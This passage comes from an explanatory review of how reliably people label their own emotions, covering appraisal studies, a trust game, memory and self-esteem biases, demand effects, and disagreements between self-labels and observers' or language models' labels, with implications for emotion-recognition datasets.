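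This simplified example uses invented numbers and only two questions. Suppose rage has a profile of 4 for power and 4 for adjustment, and fear has 1 and 2. The presenter's manager cuts her off in the middle of her talk. She labels her emotion "rage" but gives 2 for power and 3 for adjustment. Her distance from rage is 2 + 1 = 3, and her distance from fear is 1 + 1 = 2, so the program predicts fear.

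The program's first guess matched one of the person's labels in 51% of 5,969 episodes. Random guesses would have matched about 15% if everyone had chosen two labels. Scherer and Meuleman give separate hit rates only for four families of emotion:

| Family of the chosen label | Episodes | Predicted correctly | Most frequent wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (joy, pleasure, pride) | 1,492 | 71% | Distress (20%) |
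| Distress (anxiety, fear, sadness, despair) | 2,732 | 71% | Anger (19%) |
| Anger (rage, irritation, disgust, contempt) | 1,273 | 37% | Distress (58%) |
| Shame and guilt | 472 | 5% | Distress (65%) |

Overall, the program picked the right family 59% of the time. Random guessing among the four families would be right 25% of the time, but always answering "distress" would be right 46% of the time. The program was better at separating pleasant from unpleasant emotions, getting 88% of the episodes right, against 75% for always answering "unpleasant". Compared with always giving the most common answer, using people's answers about the event eliminated about half of the errors about valence, but only about a quarter of the errors about family.

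Over half of the people who chose an anger word described an event that the program classified as a cause of distress. They may have mislabelled their feelings, but it is at least as likely that the event caused both anger and distress, since people often get angry about things that also hurt them and that they can do little to change.

The 5% for shame and guilt is probably due more to the program than to people mislabeling their feelings. The program predicted this family of emotions only 107 times, although people chose it 472 times. Scherer and Meuleman also compared people's answers with a separate study of what emotion words mean to people. For shame, the average answers correlated at 0.72 with the meaning of the word, but at only 0.39 with the theory's profile. People who reported shame had therefore described the sort of event that other people associate with shame, even though it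 didn't fit the theory's profile well. For guilt, both correlations were modest (0.47 and 0.44), so the source of the mismatch is harder to identify.

This test compares one self-report with another, because the same person supplies the label and the answers. Suppose a woman was frightened when a dog ran at her, but now remembers being furious with its owner. She chooses "rage", then answers that the owner was to blame and that she could have dealt with him. The program predicts rage, and this is scored as correct even though the label is wrong. Scherer and Meuleman acknowledge that people may have fitted their answers to the label they had just chosen. They think this is unlikely, partly because people had already described the event in their own words. But a person can describe an event without deciding how much power she had over it, so the label could still influence her answer.

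When both of the program's guesses differed from people's own labels, it showed them the guesses and asked what they thought. Only 21% called the result completely wrong. Their labels may have left out part of what they felt, or they may just have been agreeable.

### Anger, guilt and pride in a money game

Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, had a better record of the situation because their participants played a game on computers. In each of 229 pairs, a trustee promised to return some money if an investor took a risk. The investor could keep $5 or give it up so that the trustee received $20. The trustee then decided how much to send back and could break the promise. Afterwards both players rated 20 emotions on a five-point scale.

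In the 191 pairs where the investor took the risk, the amount returned explained 51% of the variation in investors' anger and 33% in their happiness. Among trustees, it explained 28% of the variation in guilt, 18% in shame and 7% in pride. The low figure for pride doesn't mean that trustees mislabelled it, because one trustee may be proud of keeping a promise, another of making $20, and a third may feel no pride in doing what he said he would do.

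The experiment also tested whether the reported emotions predicted later behaviour. The researchers announced an unexpected second round with the same partner and let trustees send a message first. Among trustees who had fallen short of their promises by the same amount, each extra point of reported guilt multiplied the odds of an apology by about 3.6, and each extra point of shame multiplied them by 2.9. Pride had no significant effect. When the analysis included all these emotions together, only guilt still predicted an apology, so shame may have predicted it only because guilty people also tend to feel ashamed. Only 36 trustees had broken their promises, a small sample for separating two such similar feelings.

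Among trustees who had kept their first promise, those who reported more shame returned less in the second round. The researchers had predicted that trustees who reported more shame would be more trustworthy in that round.

Anger ratings fit the situation better than they predicted reinvestment. Investors' emotions together predicted whether they would invest again, but anger had no detectable effect of its own. This is weak evidence against the anger ratings, because angry investors are usually frustrated too, and the effects of the two emotions are hard to separate when an analysis includes both.

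### Strong and weak feelings

No good study seems to settle whether people label strong feelings more consistently than weak ones, though we might expect them to. In a related conference talk in May, *The Momentary Reliability of Single-Item Emotion Measures In Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Dejonckheere (2026) discussed how reliability varies with the situation, the time and the person.

Ratings show large changes in feeling more reliably than small ones, even if people rate both with equal care. If each rating has a typical error of 8 points, the difference between two ratings has a typical error of about 11 points (8 × √2). If the presenter's anxiety rises from 10 to 70, random error is very unlikely to hide the increase. If it rises from 10 to 18, her ratings will show a fall about one time in four, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

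Scherer and Meuleman think their program succeeded partly because people had recalled intense emotions, but their study had no mild episodes for comparison. Laboratory experiments usually lack intense episodes. Larradet and colleagues note that ethics committees tend to accept only mild ways of inducing emotions such as anger and sadness, so few experiments can compare how people label mild and intense anger.

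How accurately people appear to label near-neutral feelings depends on where the scale puts neutral. Neutral is at the low end of a slider from "not at all angry" to "very angry", where Dejonckheere and colleagues found smaller errors, but in the middle of a slider from negative to positive, where they found larger ones. The sliders in the 2022 study by Cloos and colleagues also started at the midpoint, so on a negative-to-positive slider, someone who barely moved it would look the same as someone who felt neutral.

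The ends of a scale can make people look more consistent than they are. Suppose someone's anger is 3 on a scale from 0 to 100, and her ratings normally vary by up to 8 points either way. She can't go below 0, so her ratings will fall between 0 and 11, a range of 11 points. If her anger were 50, they would fall between 42 and 58, a range of 16 points. Her ratings of slight anger vary less even though she is no better at judging it.

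This floor effect is a serious problem for negative emotions, because people rarely report them. In the money game, 86% of the ratings for negative emotions were the lowest possible, compared with 17% of those for positive emotions. At that rate, two unrelated sets of negative ratings would match at the lowest point 74% of the time by chance (0.86 × 0.86). Ratings of negative emotions are also low in everyday life. In *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions*, people rated their current feelings seven times a day for two weeks on a scale from 1 to 4. Anger averaged 1.11 and fear 1.12, while happiness averaged 2.05.

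The upper limit of a rating scale has a similar effect on reports of very strong feelings. Someone who has already rated her anger 5 out of 5 can't report that she has become angrier, so two different levels of anger get the same label.

High arousal may also blur the distinctions between emotions. Koval and colleagues' finding about stressful days fits this, and Cloos and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people under stress focus more on whether a feeling is good or bad. But stress isn't the same as arousal, since a football fan can be very excited without being stressed.

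The way intensity is calculated can also produce the pattern by itself. *Emotion Differentiation in Adolescents* measures the intensity of negative emotion by averaging 0-to-10 ratings of words such as "angry", "sad", "anxious" and "depressed". The average can reach 10 only if every word gets a 10, so the most intense moments will look undifferentiated even if the person can tell the feelings apart. A convincing test would vary arousal while keeping valence the same, but there seems to be no good study that does this.

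### Mixed feelings

Many feelings don't fit a single label. In Scherer and Meuleman's study, 72% of people chose two emotions when they could have chosen one. The 13 emotion words make 78 possible pairs, and at least one person chose each pair except fear and contempt. People chose pride more often with joy or pleasure than alone. Some combined joy with fear, often when describing a dramatic event such as the birth of a first child.

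People sometimes tick two labels without having felt two emotions at once. They may be unsure whether "sadness" or "despair" is the better word. They may have felt one emotion after the other, such as anger at a setback and then sadness about it. Or the list may lack the right word, so they use two others to approximate it.

A single valence scale doesn't show mixed feelings. Kron and colleagues describe two pictures, one of a mushroom and one erotic, that both received an average rating close to neutral. When people in an earlier study rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, they reported moderate to strong feelings about the erotic picture. In Kron's experiment, ratings on the single scale almost exactly matched the pleasant rating minus the unpleasant one, with a correlation of 0.96. A person who feels 5 of each therefore scores 0, the same as a person who feels nothing.

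Averages can exaggerate mixed feelings, because a picture that half the viewers like and half dislike will also look mixed. Kron and colleagues therefore took the smaller of each student's two ratings for each picture, which is above zero only if that student reported both kinds of feeling. The smaller rating averaged 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 8, so students did have mixed feelings, but mostly slight ones.

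Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to measure valence on one scale or two, and Russell and Carroll note that different research traditions have grown up around each answer. Morris added separate scales for happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety to the mood map so that people could record a good and a bad mood at once, but reported that nobody had complained about being unable to do so. Developers who want to tell mixed feelings from neutral ones should still use two scales. There seems to be no good study of whether people repeat mixed labels consistently, or whether those labels predict people's behavior.

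### Moods without an object

People can feel gloomy all afternoon without being gloomy about anything. Valence questions suit such moods because people can answer them without saying what the feeling is about. But it is hard to test whether a mood label fits the situation, since there may be no event to compare it with. Scherer and Meuleman's program, for example, needed an event to start from.

The timing of a label matters less for moods than for brief emotions. Healey and colleagues found that their analysis of emotional events depended heavily on choosing the right stretch of sensor data around each report. If someone is angry for two minutes and reports it as happening ten minutes later than it did, the label will be attached to the wrong data. The same error would usually do no harm if the person felt gloomy all afternoon. Larradet and colleagues therefore suggest that prompts at regular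 intervals are better suited to moods than to brief emotions.

A person's usual level of feeling also seems fairly repeatable. In *Feasibility and validity of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, heart patients' average ratings on odd and even days correlated at 0.95 for sadness, 0.83 for anxiety and 0.79 for happiness. But averaging over many days cancels out most of the random error, so these figures don't show how reliable any single label is. There seems to be no good comparison of how well people label emotions about something and how well they label moods that aren't about anything in particular.

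### Shame and envy

People may know exactly what they feel but not want to admit it when the emotion is socially awkward. The players in the money game were anonymous to each other, which made honesty easier, but shame still fitted the situation less well than guilt did. Anonymity may be the reason, since people often feel ashamed because of what others will think of them, and nobody could identify a trustee who broke a promise.

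Envy is missing from much of this research. It was not among Scherer and Meuleman's 13 emotions or the 22 feelings in the 2022 study by Cloos and colleagues. A participant who recalled being envious might have had to report irritation and sadness instead, which would also have added to the count of mixed feelings. There seems to be no good study of how well people label envy by any of the three yardsticks. Researchers could test it much as Schniter and Sheremeta tested guilt, for example by paying one player more than another for the same work and recording what the lower-paid player does next.

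### The evidence by emotion

| Emotion or dimension | Evidence | Yardstick | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Reliability of about 0.72 for one mood scale | Repeatability | Moderate; the questions were nearly identical |
| Valence | Program separated pleasant from unpleasant labels in 88% of episodes | Fit with the situation | Moderate; both sides were self-reports |
| Arousal | Healey and colleagues' participants misread the axis | Agreement with people's own comments | Weak; 19 people |
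| Anger | Reliability of 0.26 among patients | Repeatability (rough version) | Weak; counts anything unique to anger as error |
| Anger | Amount returned explained 51% of the variation | Fit with the situation | Fairly strong, for one kind of event |
| Happiness | Amount returned explained 33%; program identified the family in 71% of episodes | Fit with the situation | Moderate |
| Fear and sadness | Program identified the distress family in 71% of episodes | Fit with the situation | Weak; no separate hit rates |
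| Guilt | Amount returned explained 28%; guilt predicted apologies | Fit with the situation and later behaviour | Moderate; few broken promises |
| Shame | Amount returned explained 18%; no clear effect on apologies apart from guilt | Fit with the situation and later behaviour | Weak |
| Pride | Amount returned explained 7%; no significant effect on apologies | Fit with the situation and later behaviour | Weak; many possible reasons for pride |
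| Strong compared with weak feelings | Errors are smaller near the ends of a scale | Repeatability | Weak; floor and ceiling effects could explain it |
| Mixed feelings | 72% of people chose two labels | None of the three | Good evidence that people report them, none on accuracy |
| Moods without an object | No good study | None | None |
| Envy | No good study | None | None |

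## How memory, self-image and the question shape the answer

People can know what they feel and have a word for it, yet still give a label that doesn't match the feeling, because of when or how a researcher asks. People asked "How anxious are you?" can report what they feel at that moment, but when asked "How anxious have you been this year?" they may answer from what they believe about themselves. A question can also suggest which answer the researcher expects, and answering it can change the feeling. Many of these errors are systematic, so collecting more answers from the same person doesn't cancel them out.

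### Feelings, episodes and beliefs

Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, proposed what they call the accessibility model of emotional self-report. It separates emotions, which happen at a particular time and place, from beliefs about emotions, which are general. People answer with the most specific information they can still reach. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things* lists the model's four kinds of information, which the presenter might use like this:

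| Question | What she draws on |
|---|---|
| "How anxious are you right now?" | The feeling itself |
| "How anxious were you during this morning's talk?" | Memories of particular moments, such as losing her place on the third slide |
| "How anxious were you during that talk two years ago?" | A belief about the situation: talks make people nervous |
| "How anxious are you in general?" | A belief about herself: "I'm a calm person" |

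According to the model, nobody can store a feeling and bring it back later. The presenter remembers details of the talk and works out from them how anxious she must have been. As the details fade, she relies more on her beliefs.

*Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) explains that the model grew out of research on men and women. Women reported being more emotional than men mainly when researchers asked about the past, imagined situations or life in general. The difference was smaller when people reported what they felt at that moment. The proposed explanation is that women believe they are more emotional than men, and that this belief matters most when there is no current feeling to report.

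People's beliefs about themselves change slowly, so someone who reports her feelings based on those beliefs will probably give much the same answer next week. Her labels could therefore become more consistent but less accurate, and a developer who checked only for consistency would prefer them.

### Looking for the switch in response times

Robinson and Clore tested the model by timing people's answers. If people recall episodes and add them up, they should need more time for a longer period. If they consult a belief, "the last few years" should take them no longer than "the last few months". Robinson and Clore found that response times rose as the period grew from the present moment to a few weeks, then levelled off or fell. They concluded that people switch from episodes to beliefs at around that point.

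Walentynowicz, Schneider and Stone (2018), in *The effects of time frames on self-report*, tried to locate the switch more precisely. They analysed answers from 469 American adults, who rated eight states, including sadness, anger and pain, over 12 periods from "now" to "last year" and "in general". To keep the task short, each person rated a random 59 of the 96 combinations of state and period.

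They did not find a clear switch. Response times rose with the length of the period, and a straight line best described the rise for six of the eight states. When they assumed a switch at two weeks, the rise was flatter beyond that point for all eight states, as the model predicts, but the difference was statistically significant only for anger. No other switching point fitted clearly better.

This failed replication weakens the claim that people switch suddenly from memories to beliefs more than it weakens the claim that they use beliefs at all. People may shift to beliefs gradually, or may keep trying to remember specific events when the question names a definite period. The original experiments used vague periods such as "the last few weeks", which may have discouraged people from searching their memories. In the newer study, the only vague period was "in general", and people answered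 questions about it faster than questions about "last year" for happiness, calm and anger.

People also rated their sadness 0.53 points higher on the five-point scale when asked about "last year" than when asked about their feelings "in general", and their anger 0.45 points higher. Walentynowicz and colleagues suggest that a longer period gives people more extreme episodes to remember. In an earlier study of anger that they cite, people described minor irritations when asked about the past week, and more serious events and rage when asked about the past year. People asked how they feel "in general" may not search their memory for such episodes, or may give a more flattering answer. Either way, a developer who pools the two kinds of label will mix a difference in wording with differences in feeling.

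### How self-esteem gets into the answers

Robinson and Barrett reasoned that beliefs come to mind quickly, so people's quick answers about their emotions over long periods should fit their self-image better than their slow ones. In their first study, 69 students rated how much they felt each of 60 emotions in general, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then filled in a self-esteem questionnaire. The researchers compared the faster half of each student's answers with the slower half, after adjusting for words that everyone was slow to rate.

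A second study asked 37 students how they had felt over the last couple of months or years. In a third, 44 students reported their feelings either in general or right now. The table shows how much more positive the fast answers were than the slow ones, measured as the rise in positive emotions plus the fall in negative ones. "High" and "low" self-esteem mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

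| Study and period | High self-esteem | Low self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| First: in general | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Second: last couple of months or years | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Third: in general | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Third: right now | −0.11 | 0.51 |

The first two studies fit the prediction. Students with high self-esteem described themselves as happier when they answered fast, and the effect was weaker or absent among students with low self-esteem, whose beliefs about themselves tend to be more mixed. The third study is less convincing. The difference between high and low self-esteem was not significant for feelings in general, and it was reversed for current feelings. Robinson and Barrett had expected a different pattern for current feelings, but not this one, and they call for more theory and data.

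In the third study, when students were asked how they felt in general, those with high self-esteem rated their positive emotions at 3.93, against 3.09 for those with low self-esteem. Among students who reported how they felt right now, self-esteem had no significant relation to the ratings. Labels based on general self-descriptions may therefore partly reflect how much people like themselves.

But the self-descriptions could still be right. People with high self-esteem may really have happier lives, even if everyone feels much the same while rating words in a laboratory. The studies can't show whether the fast answers were less accurate than the slow ones, because nobody had recorded what these students felt over the previous months. Testing this requires momentary and later reports from the same people.

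### Feelings in class and feelings in general

For *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?*, Keller, Yanagida and colleagues (2025) collected momentary and general reports of emotion from 161 Swiss secondary-school students. For about ten school days in each of three years, a device prompted the students once during each lesson in four subjects to rate statements such as "At the moment, I am angry" from 1 to 5. Afterwards they rated general statements about each subject, such as "In German classes, I am usually angry".

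| Emotion | Correlation between the two, averaged over three years | Momentary average, final year | General description, final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.61 | 2.62 | 3.01 |
| Anxiety | 0.54 | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Pride | 0.52 | 2.12 | 2.47 |
| Anger | 0.49 | 1.96 | 2.35 |
| Enjoyment | 0.42 | 2.55 | 2.67 |
| Shame | 0.39 | 1.51 | 1.66 |

Even for boredom, the two measures shared only about 37% of their variation (0.61 squared). In the final year, students described themselves as significantly more bored, proud, angry and ashamed than they did in their momentary reports. Only the gap for pride was significant in all three years.

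Psychologists call this kind of overstatement the memory-experience gap. *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* notes that people tend to overestimate both positive and negative past emotions, usually the negative ones more. The students didn't fit this pattern, since they overstated their pride but not their anxiety.

Memory and beliefs don't explain all the disagreement. Students answered only one general question per emotion and subject, so random error lowered the correlations. The questions also differed. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that the general statements may measure how often students feel an emotion, while the momentary ones measure how strongly they feel it. A student who is slightly angry in every lesson could truthfully rate her anger 2 each time and still agree strongly that she is "usually angry".

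People report their feelings more accurately when the question covers a definite, recent period. In an experiment that Keller and colleagues cite, participants rated their emotions after reading each of several texts and then gave one rating for all the reading. The correlations between the overall rating and the earlier ones were between 0.65 and 0.83. When students recalled, days or weeks later, how they had felt on a holiday, the correlations with their ratings during the holiday were between 0.53 and 0.70.

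Another study they cite, by Andreas Neubauer and colleagues, compared momentary ratings with end-of-day ratings. The two correlated at about 0.6 across a person's days, but at 0.97 across people when each person's ratings were averaged over all the days. An end-of-day label is therefore much better at showing who is generally happier than at showing which of a person's days were good.

### Peaks and endings

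Later reports of emotion differ from momentary ones partly because people don't give every moment equal weight. The review *Bias in predicted and remembered emotion* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2018) explains that people overestimate their overall reaction because they focus on salient moments, such as the most intense and the last. According to the peak-end rule, the remembered rating is roughly the average of the ratings at those two moments.

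Suppose the presenter's anxiety in five equal parts of her talk is 20, 30, 90, 30 and 30. Her average is 40, but the rule predicts that she will remember 60, the average of 90 and 30. If the talk continues for another five parts at 30, her average falls to 35, while the prediction stays at 60 because the peak and the end have not changed.

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from a study of colonoscopy patients. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had patients rate their pain every minute during the procedure and then judge the procedure as a whole. The overall judgements followed the worst pain and the pain in the final minutes, and hardly depended on how long the procedure lasted. But a medical procedure has a clear beginning and end, so the rule may work less well for a whole day at the office.

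A different distortion appears when people compare two feelings: current emotions seem more intense than previous ones, according to *Immediacy bias in emotion perception*. The bias shrank when the researchers reminded people that information about emotions fades from memory. This bias can coexist with the memory-experience gap, since the presenter could overstate how anxious she was during the talk as a whole and still rank this afternoon's annoyance above this morning's equally strong anxiety.

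### Remembering an emotion and remembering a mood

The direction of the error depends partly on whether people recall a reaction to an event or their general mood. A few days after the American presidential elections of 2008 and 2012, Kaplan, Levine and colleagues asked people how they felt about the result and how they felt in general (*Forgetting Feelings*, 2016). Participants recalled both a month later.

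Participants remembered their emotion about the election more accurately than their general mood, and the errors went in opposite directions. They underestimated how strongly they had felt about the election, partly because it had come to seem less important. But they overestimated the intensity of their general mood, and a strong reaction to the election contributed to this. They may have remembered the election and forgotten the ordinary things that also affected their mood that week.

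After the 2016 election, 957 people rated how happy, angry and scared they were about Donald Trump's victory, and recalled those ratings three weeks later. In *Predicted and remembered emotion*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2020) combined the answers into a score from −8 (most negative) to 8 (most positive). The remembered and original scores correlated strongly, at 0.93, but people could get fairly close without remembering the feeling if they remembered which side they were on. The average score was above 2.75 among people who thought the result was good for the country and below −4.50 among those who thought it was bad.

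In the same study, the group's average moved by only 0.24 points, from −2.09 to −1.85, but individual memories were off by 1.31 points on average. The errors partly cancelled out in the group average because some people remembered feeling better than they had reported and others worse. Part of the individual error is random error in the two ratings. Another part was systematic, because people whose opinion of the result had changed more also remembered their feelings less accurately. That part was small, since the statistical model that included changes of opinion explained only 2% of the variation in accuracy.

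Changes of opinion seem to affect remembered emotion more when people learn something new. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues describe in their review, students rated their anxiety before an exam and recalled it a week later. Compared with students who didn't yet know their grade, those who had learned that they did well underestimated how anxious they had been, and those who had learned that they did badly overestimated it. The presenter might remember being calmer during her talk than she was if her manager praises it before she fills in the form.

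Memory can also change the mix of emotions people report. In *Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events* (2021), Levine, Murphy and colleagues followed 571 people for six months after the 2016 US election and 733 people for six months after Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. In both groups, people overestimated how angry they had been and underestimated how happy and afraid they had been. If a developer asked people to choose one emotion after such a delay, some who had mainly been afraid might well choose "angry".

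A good memory for facts did not prevent these errors. The American group included 33 people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall personal and public events from decades ago in extraordinary detail. They remembered facts about the election better than other people did, but they remembered their feelings no better. In the three-week study, people who were more confident in their memories made only slightly smaller errors (a correlation of −0.17), so a developer who kept only the confident answers would still keep many inaccurate ones.

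### Labels collected after a session or at the end of a day

Many datasets have one label for a whole session. If the presenter gives her talk an anxiety rating of 60 and a developer attaches that number to all five parts, four parts will be rated at least twice as high as the anxiety she felt, and the worst part will be rated too low. A system trained on these labels would learn to classify calm speech as anxious. The label may still be useful if the developer treats it as a description of the whole talk and trains the system on the whole recording.

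Developers can ask better questions. "How anxious were you at the worst moment?" is probably easier to answer accurately than "How anxious were you overall?", because people remember the intensity of an emotion better than their overall experience, as Levine and colleagues conclude in their review. A form should also name the period it covers, since some people could take "today" to mean the talk and others the whole working day, and people should fill it in before they get any feedback on how the session went.

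How much these errors harm emotion recognition depends on how they vary. If everyone overstates past anxiety by the same amount, a system can still learn who was more anxious and when. If people with high self-esteem understate their anxiety and others don't, the labels will rank people wrongly. A system that detects confidence in a speaker's voice could then match the labels more closely without detecting anxiety any better.

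### Expected and flattering answers

Psychologists use the term demand characteristics for hints about what participants in an experiment are supposed to feel. Moulds and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 250 effects of induced moods, in which the effects were weaker when researchers had controlled for such hints, for example by hiding the purpose of the experiment or telling participants to expect the opposite effect. Participants' expectations therefore probably account for part of the usual effect.

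Moulds and colleagues' own experiment shows how much a small change in procedure can matter. They calculated a mood score, from −116 to 116, by subtracting each person's average rating for negative words from their average for positive words. Among people who only looked at the pictures, the average score was 51 after happy pictures and −28 after sad ones, a gap of 79 points. Among people who also rated each picture, the averages were 37 and −7, a gap of about 43 points.

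The experimenters gave both groups hints. They told the people who rated the pictures to try to feel the emotion in each one, and told the others that a future study needed to know how happy or sad the pictures made people feel. If participants had simply followed these hints, the group told to feel the emotion should have shown the larger gap, but it showed the smaller one. Moulds and colleagues suggest that rating the pictures may have taken up attention and weakened the mood itself. It is unclear how much of either gap reflected real feeling.

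People who watch a sad film may report the sadness they think is expected of them. This demand effect biases everyone's reports in the same direction, so averaging the reports of 100 viewers removes much of the random error but not the bias. A system trained on recordings of those viewers might also predict their reports well by recognising the film, perhaps from its soundtrack, rather than their emotions.

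Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Sometimes people do this knowingly, as when the presenter hides her anxiety from her manager. Anonymous forms help in those cases, but not when people believe their own flattering answers, as repressors seem to. Robinson and Barrett cite experiments by Delroy Paulhus and colleagues in which people described their traits more favourably when they were distracted or overloaded, which suggests that some of this flattery is automatic.

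Making people answer quickly is therefore unlikely to make them more candid. In the first self-esteem study, students' fast answers reported slightly more positive emotion than their slow ones (an average of 3.62 against 3.50) and slightly less negative emotion (1.90 against 2.06).

### First answers and careless answers

People often report stronger negative feelings in their first survey than in later ones, which may be because they feel better by then. To test this explanation, Shrout and colleagues (2018), in *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports*, ran four field experiments that randomly assigned people to start a series of surveys at different times. On the same date, some people were answering for the first time while others had answered before. Random assignment should make the two groups' feelings similar on average, so a difference in their answers points to the effect of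 having answered before.

People's first answers were higher than their later ones, and the difference was larger for negative feelings than for positive ones and for inner states than for behaviour. Shrout and colleagues conclude that the first answers are too high. But the later answers could be too low, for instance because people learn that reporting a problem leads to more questions. This is hard to rule out without an outside measure of the feeling. Either way, the error is systematic, so a developer who compares a one-off survey with the tenth day of a diary study could mistake it for a difference in mood. If Shrout and colleagues are right, discarding the first survey as practice would reduce the problem.

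Careless answers can cause both kinds of error. Someone who clicks at random adds random error and lowers the reliability of the ratings. Someone who always chooses 3 is perfectly consistent, so repeating the questions would reveal no error. If a dataset contains many clips from that person, a system could match all their labels by recognising their voice and answering 3.

Walentynowicz and colleagues inserted three check questions to catch inattentive participants. One asked which of five words was similar to "happy". The correct answer was "glad", and the other options were unrelated words such as "table". The researchers excluded 43 of the 519 people they recruited (8.3%) for failing at least one check.

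Checks like these catch people who never pay attention but miss many who pay attention only some of the time. Someone who always clicks at random has a 20% chance of passing each question and a less than 1% chance of passing all three. Someone who clicks at random a third of the time and otherwise answers properly has a 73% chance of passing each question and a 39% chance of passing all three (0.73 cubed). The 8.3% figure therefore probably underestimates how many people answered carelessly at some point.

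Unvarying answers are harder to judge because they may be true. Lane and Trull's patients, for example, often gave every negative word the lowest rating. A patient who felt fine and one who wanted to finish quickly would have given the same answers. Including a few positive words would help to tell them apart, since someone who reports no sadness, calm or happiness either felt very little that day or stopped reading the words.

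### When answering changes the feeling

Asking people about an emotion can also affect the emotion. In *Putting Feelings Into Words*, Lieberman and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of 30 people while they looked at photographs of emotional faces. In one task, participants chose the word that matched the face's expression, such as "angry" or "scared". In another, they chose a name that matched the person's gender. The amygdala, a brain region that often responds to emotional images, was less active when they chose emotion words than when they chose names.

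This experiment shows that choosing an emotion word changes how the brain responds to an emotional picture. Researchers often cite it for the stronger claim that naming a feeling calms it, but the participants were naming the emotions of people in photographs, not their own, and amygdala activity is a poor measure of feeling.

Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, tested whether reporting an emotion changes the body's response. Participants did a difficult maths task designed to make some of them angry and others ashamed. Half reported their emotions during the experiment, and the other half filled in a questionnaire about something else. In the anger condition, participants who reported their emotions had a different pattern of cardiovascular responses from those who did not. In the shame condition, reporting made no significant difference.

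These results suggest that the effect of asking depends on the emotion, although one experiment with two emotions can't show which other emotions asking affects. The reports could still have accurately described the feeling after it changed.

When people are asked about their feelings therefore matters for emotion recognition. If a presenter wearing a heart monitor reports her anger halfway through a meeting, the data from before and after the question may come from different states. Developers could test for this as Kassam and Mendes did, by recording some people without asking them anything until the end. Otherwise, they may train a system on the heart rates of people who keep reporting their anger, then use it on drivers who haven't been asked about theirs.

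## Where self-labels and observers' labels differ

If memory, self-image and the wording of a question can all distort self-reports, a developer might prefer to ask onlookers. Several research groups have collected self-labels and onlookers' labels for the same posts, messages or recordings. The two often differ, even when the onlookers agree well among themselves. Many of these differences can be explained without assuming that the self-labels were wrong or that the onlookers were right.

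### Strangers reading other people's posts

Li and colleagues had 123 Americans label 729 of their own social media posts, ticking any that applied from 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral"). Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

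The researchers scored each group's majority view against the author's labels with a measure called F1. Suppose authors label ten posts as joyful and strangers label eight, with four posts in common. Precision, the share of the strangers' labels that match, is 4/8 = 0.5. Recall, the share of the authors' labels that the strangers found, is 4/10 = 0.4. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44

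Macro F1 is the average over all the categories, so grief counts as much as joy even though fewer people post about it.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1, 28 categories | Macro F1, seven broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographically similar strangers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Dissimilar strangers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

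The models identified more of the authors' emotions by selecting more labels, without losing precision. Merging the 28 categories into seven raised every score, so some of the mismatches were between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, but the scores were still around 0.5.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, writers labelled what each of their posts expressed, not what they had felt, and some posts were up to a year old. The low scores therefore show that strangers often miss what writers believe their words convey. Li and colleagues conclude that outsiders fail to capture writers' private states, but this experiment can't establish how often strangers misjudge feelings.

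Some authors chose labels that would be hard for a reader to guess. One introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smiley and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A reader might infer the love, but probably not the optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that contained clearly emotional language. Two of the researchers checked every label, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. They flagged 9.2% of the labels as having no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them in the analysis because they could still be true of the author.

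Bagdon and colleagues found a similar gap for posts that combined text with a picture. Three readers labelled each of 1,440 posts with the emotion they thought the author had expressed. An individual reader's labels matched another reader's (F1 of 0.57) better than they matched the author's (0.47). The gap was wider for joy, at 0.82 and 0.58. Readers therefore agreed fairly well with each other about which posts were joyful, but often disagreed with the author.

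### Trained annotators reading customers' messages

The gap can be much larger when the observers have had training. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 people play customers in written chats with what they believed was an automated agent. Student workers secretly wrote the agent's replies and steered each chat towards a good, neutral or bad ending. After twelve chats, which took about an hour and a half, the participants went back to the first one and labelled their own messages. Three annotators labelled one chat per participant, a total of 838 messages.

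The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works for any number of raters and can count partial matches. If a customer ticks "annoyance" and "disappointment" and an annotator ticks only "annoyance", they share one of two labels, so their disagreement is 0.5 instead of 1.

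Agreement between a participant and an annotator averaged an alpha of 0.21, so they disagreed 79% as much as they would have by chance. The three annotators agreed more with each other, with an alpha of 0.61.

The annotators agreed almost perfectly about which messages expressed gratitude, with a kappa of 0.96. But of the messages that either the participant or an annotator labelled as grateful, 56% had the label only from the annotator and 28% had it from both. Somebody who types "thanks" to a chatbot may just be polite. For desire, 91% of the labels came only from the annotator. "I want to change my flight" may look like desire to someone working from a list of definitions, while the customer thinks of it as a request. For admiration, fear and relief, more than 70% of the labels came only from the participant.

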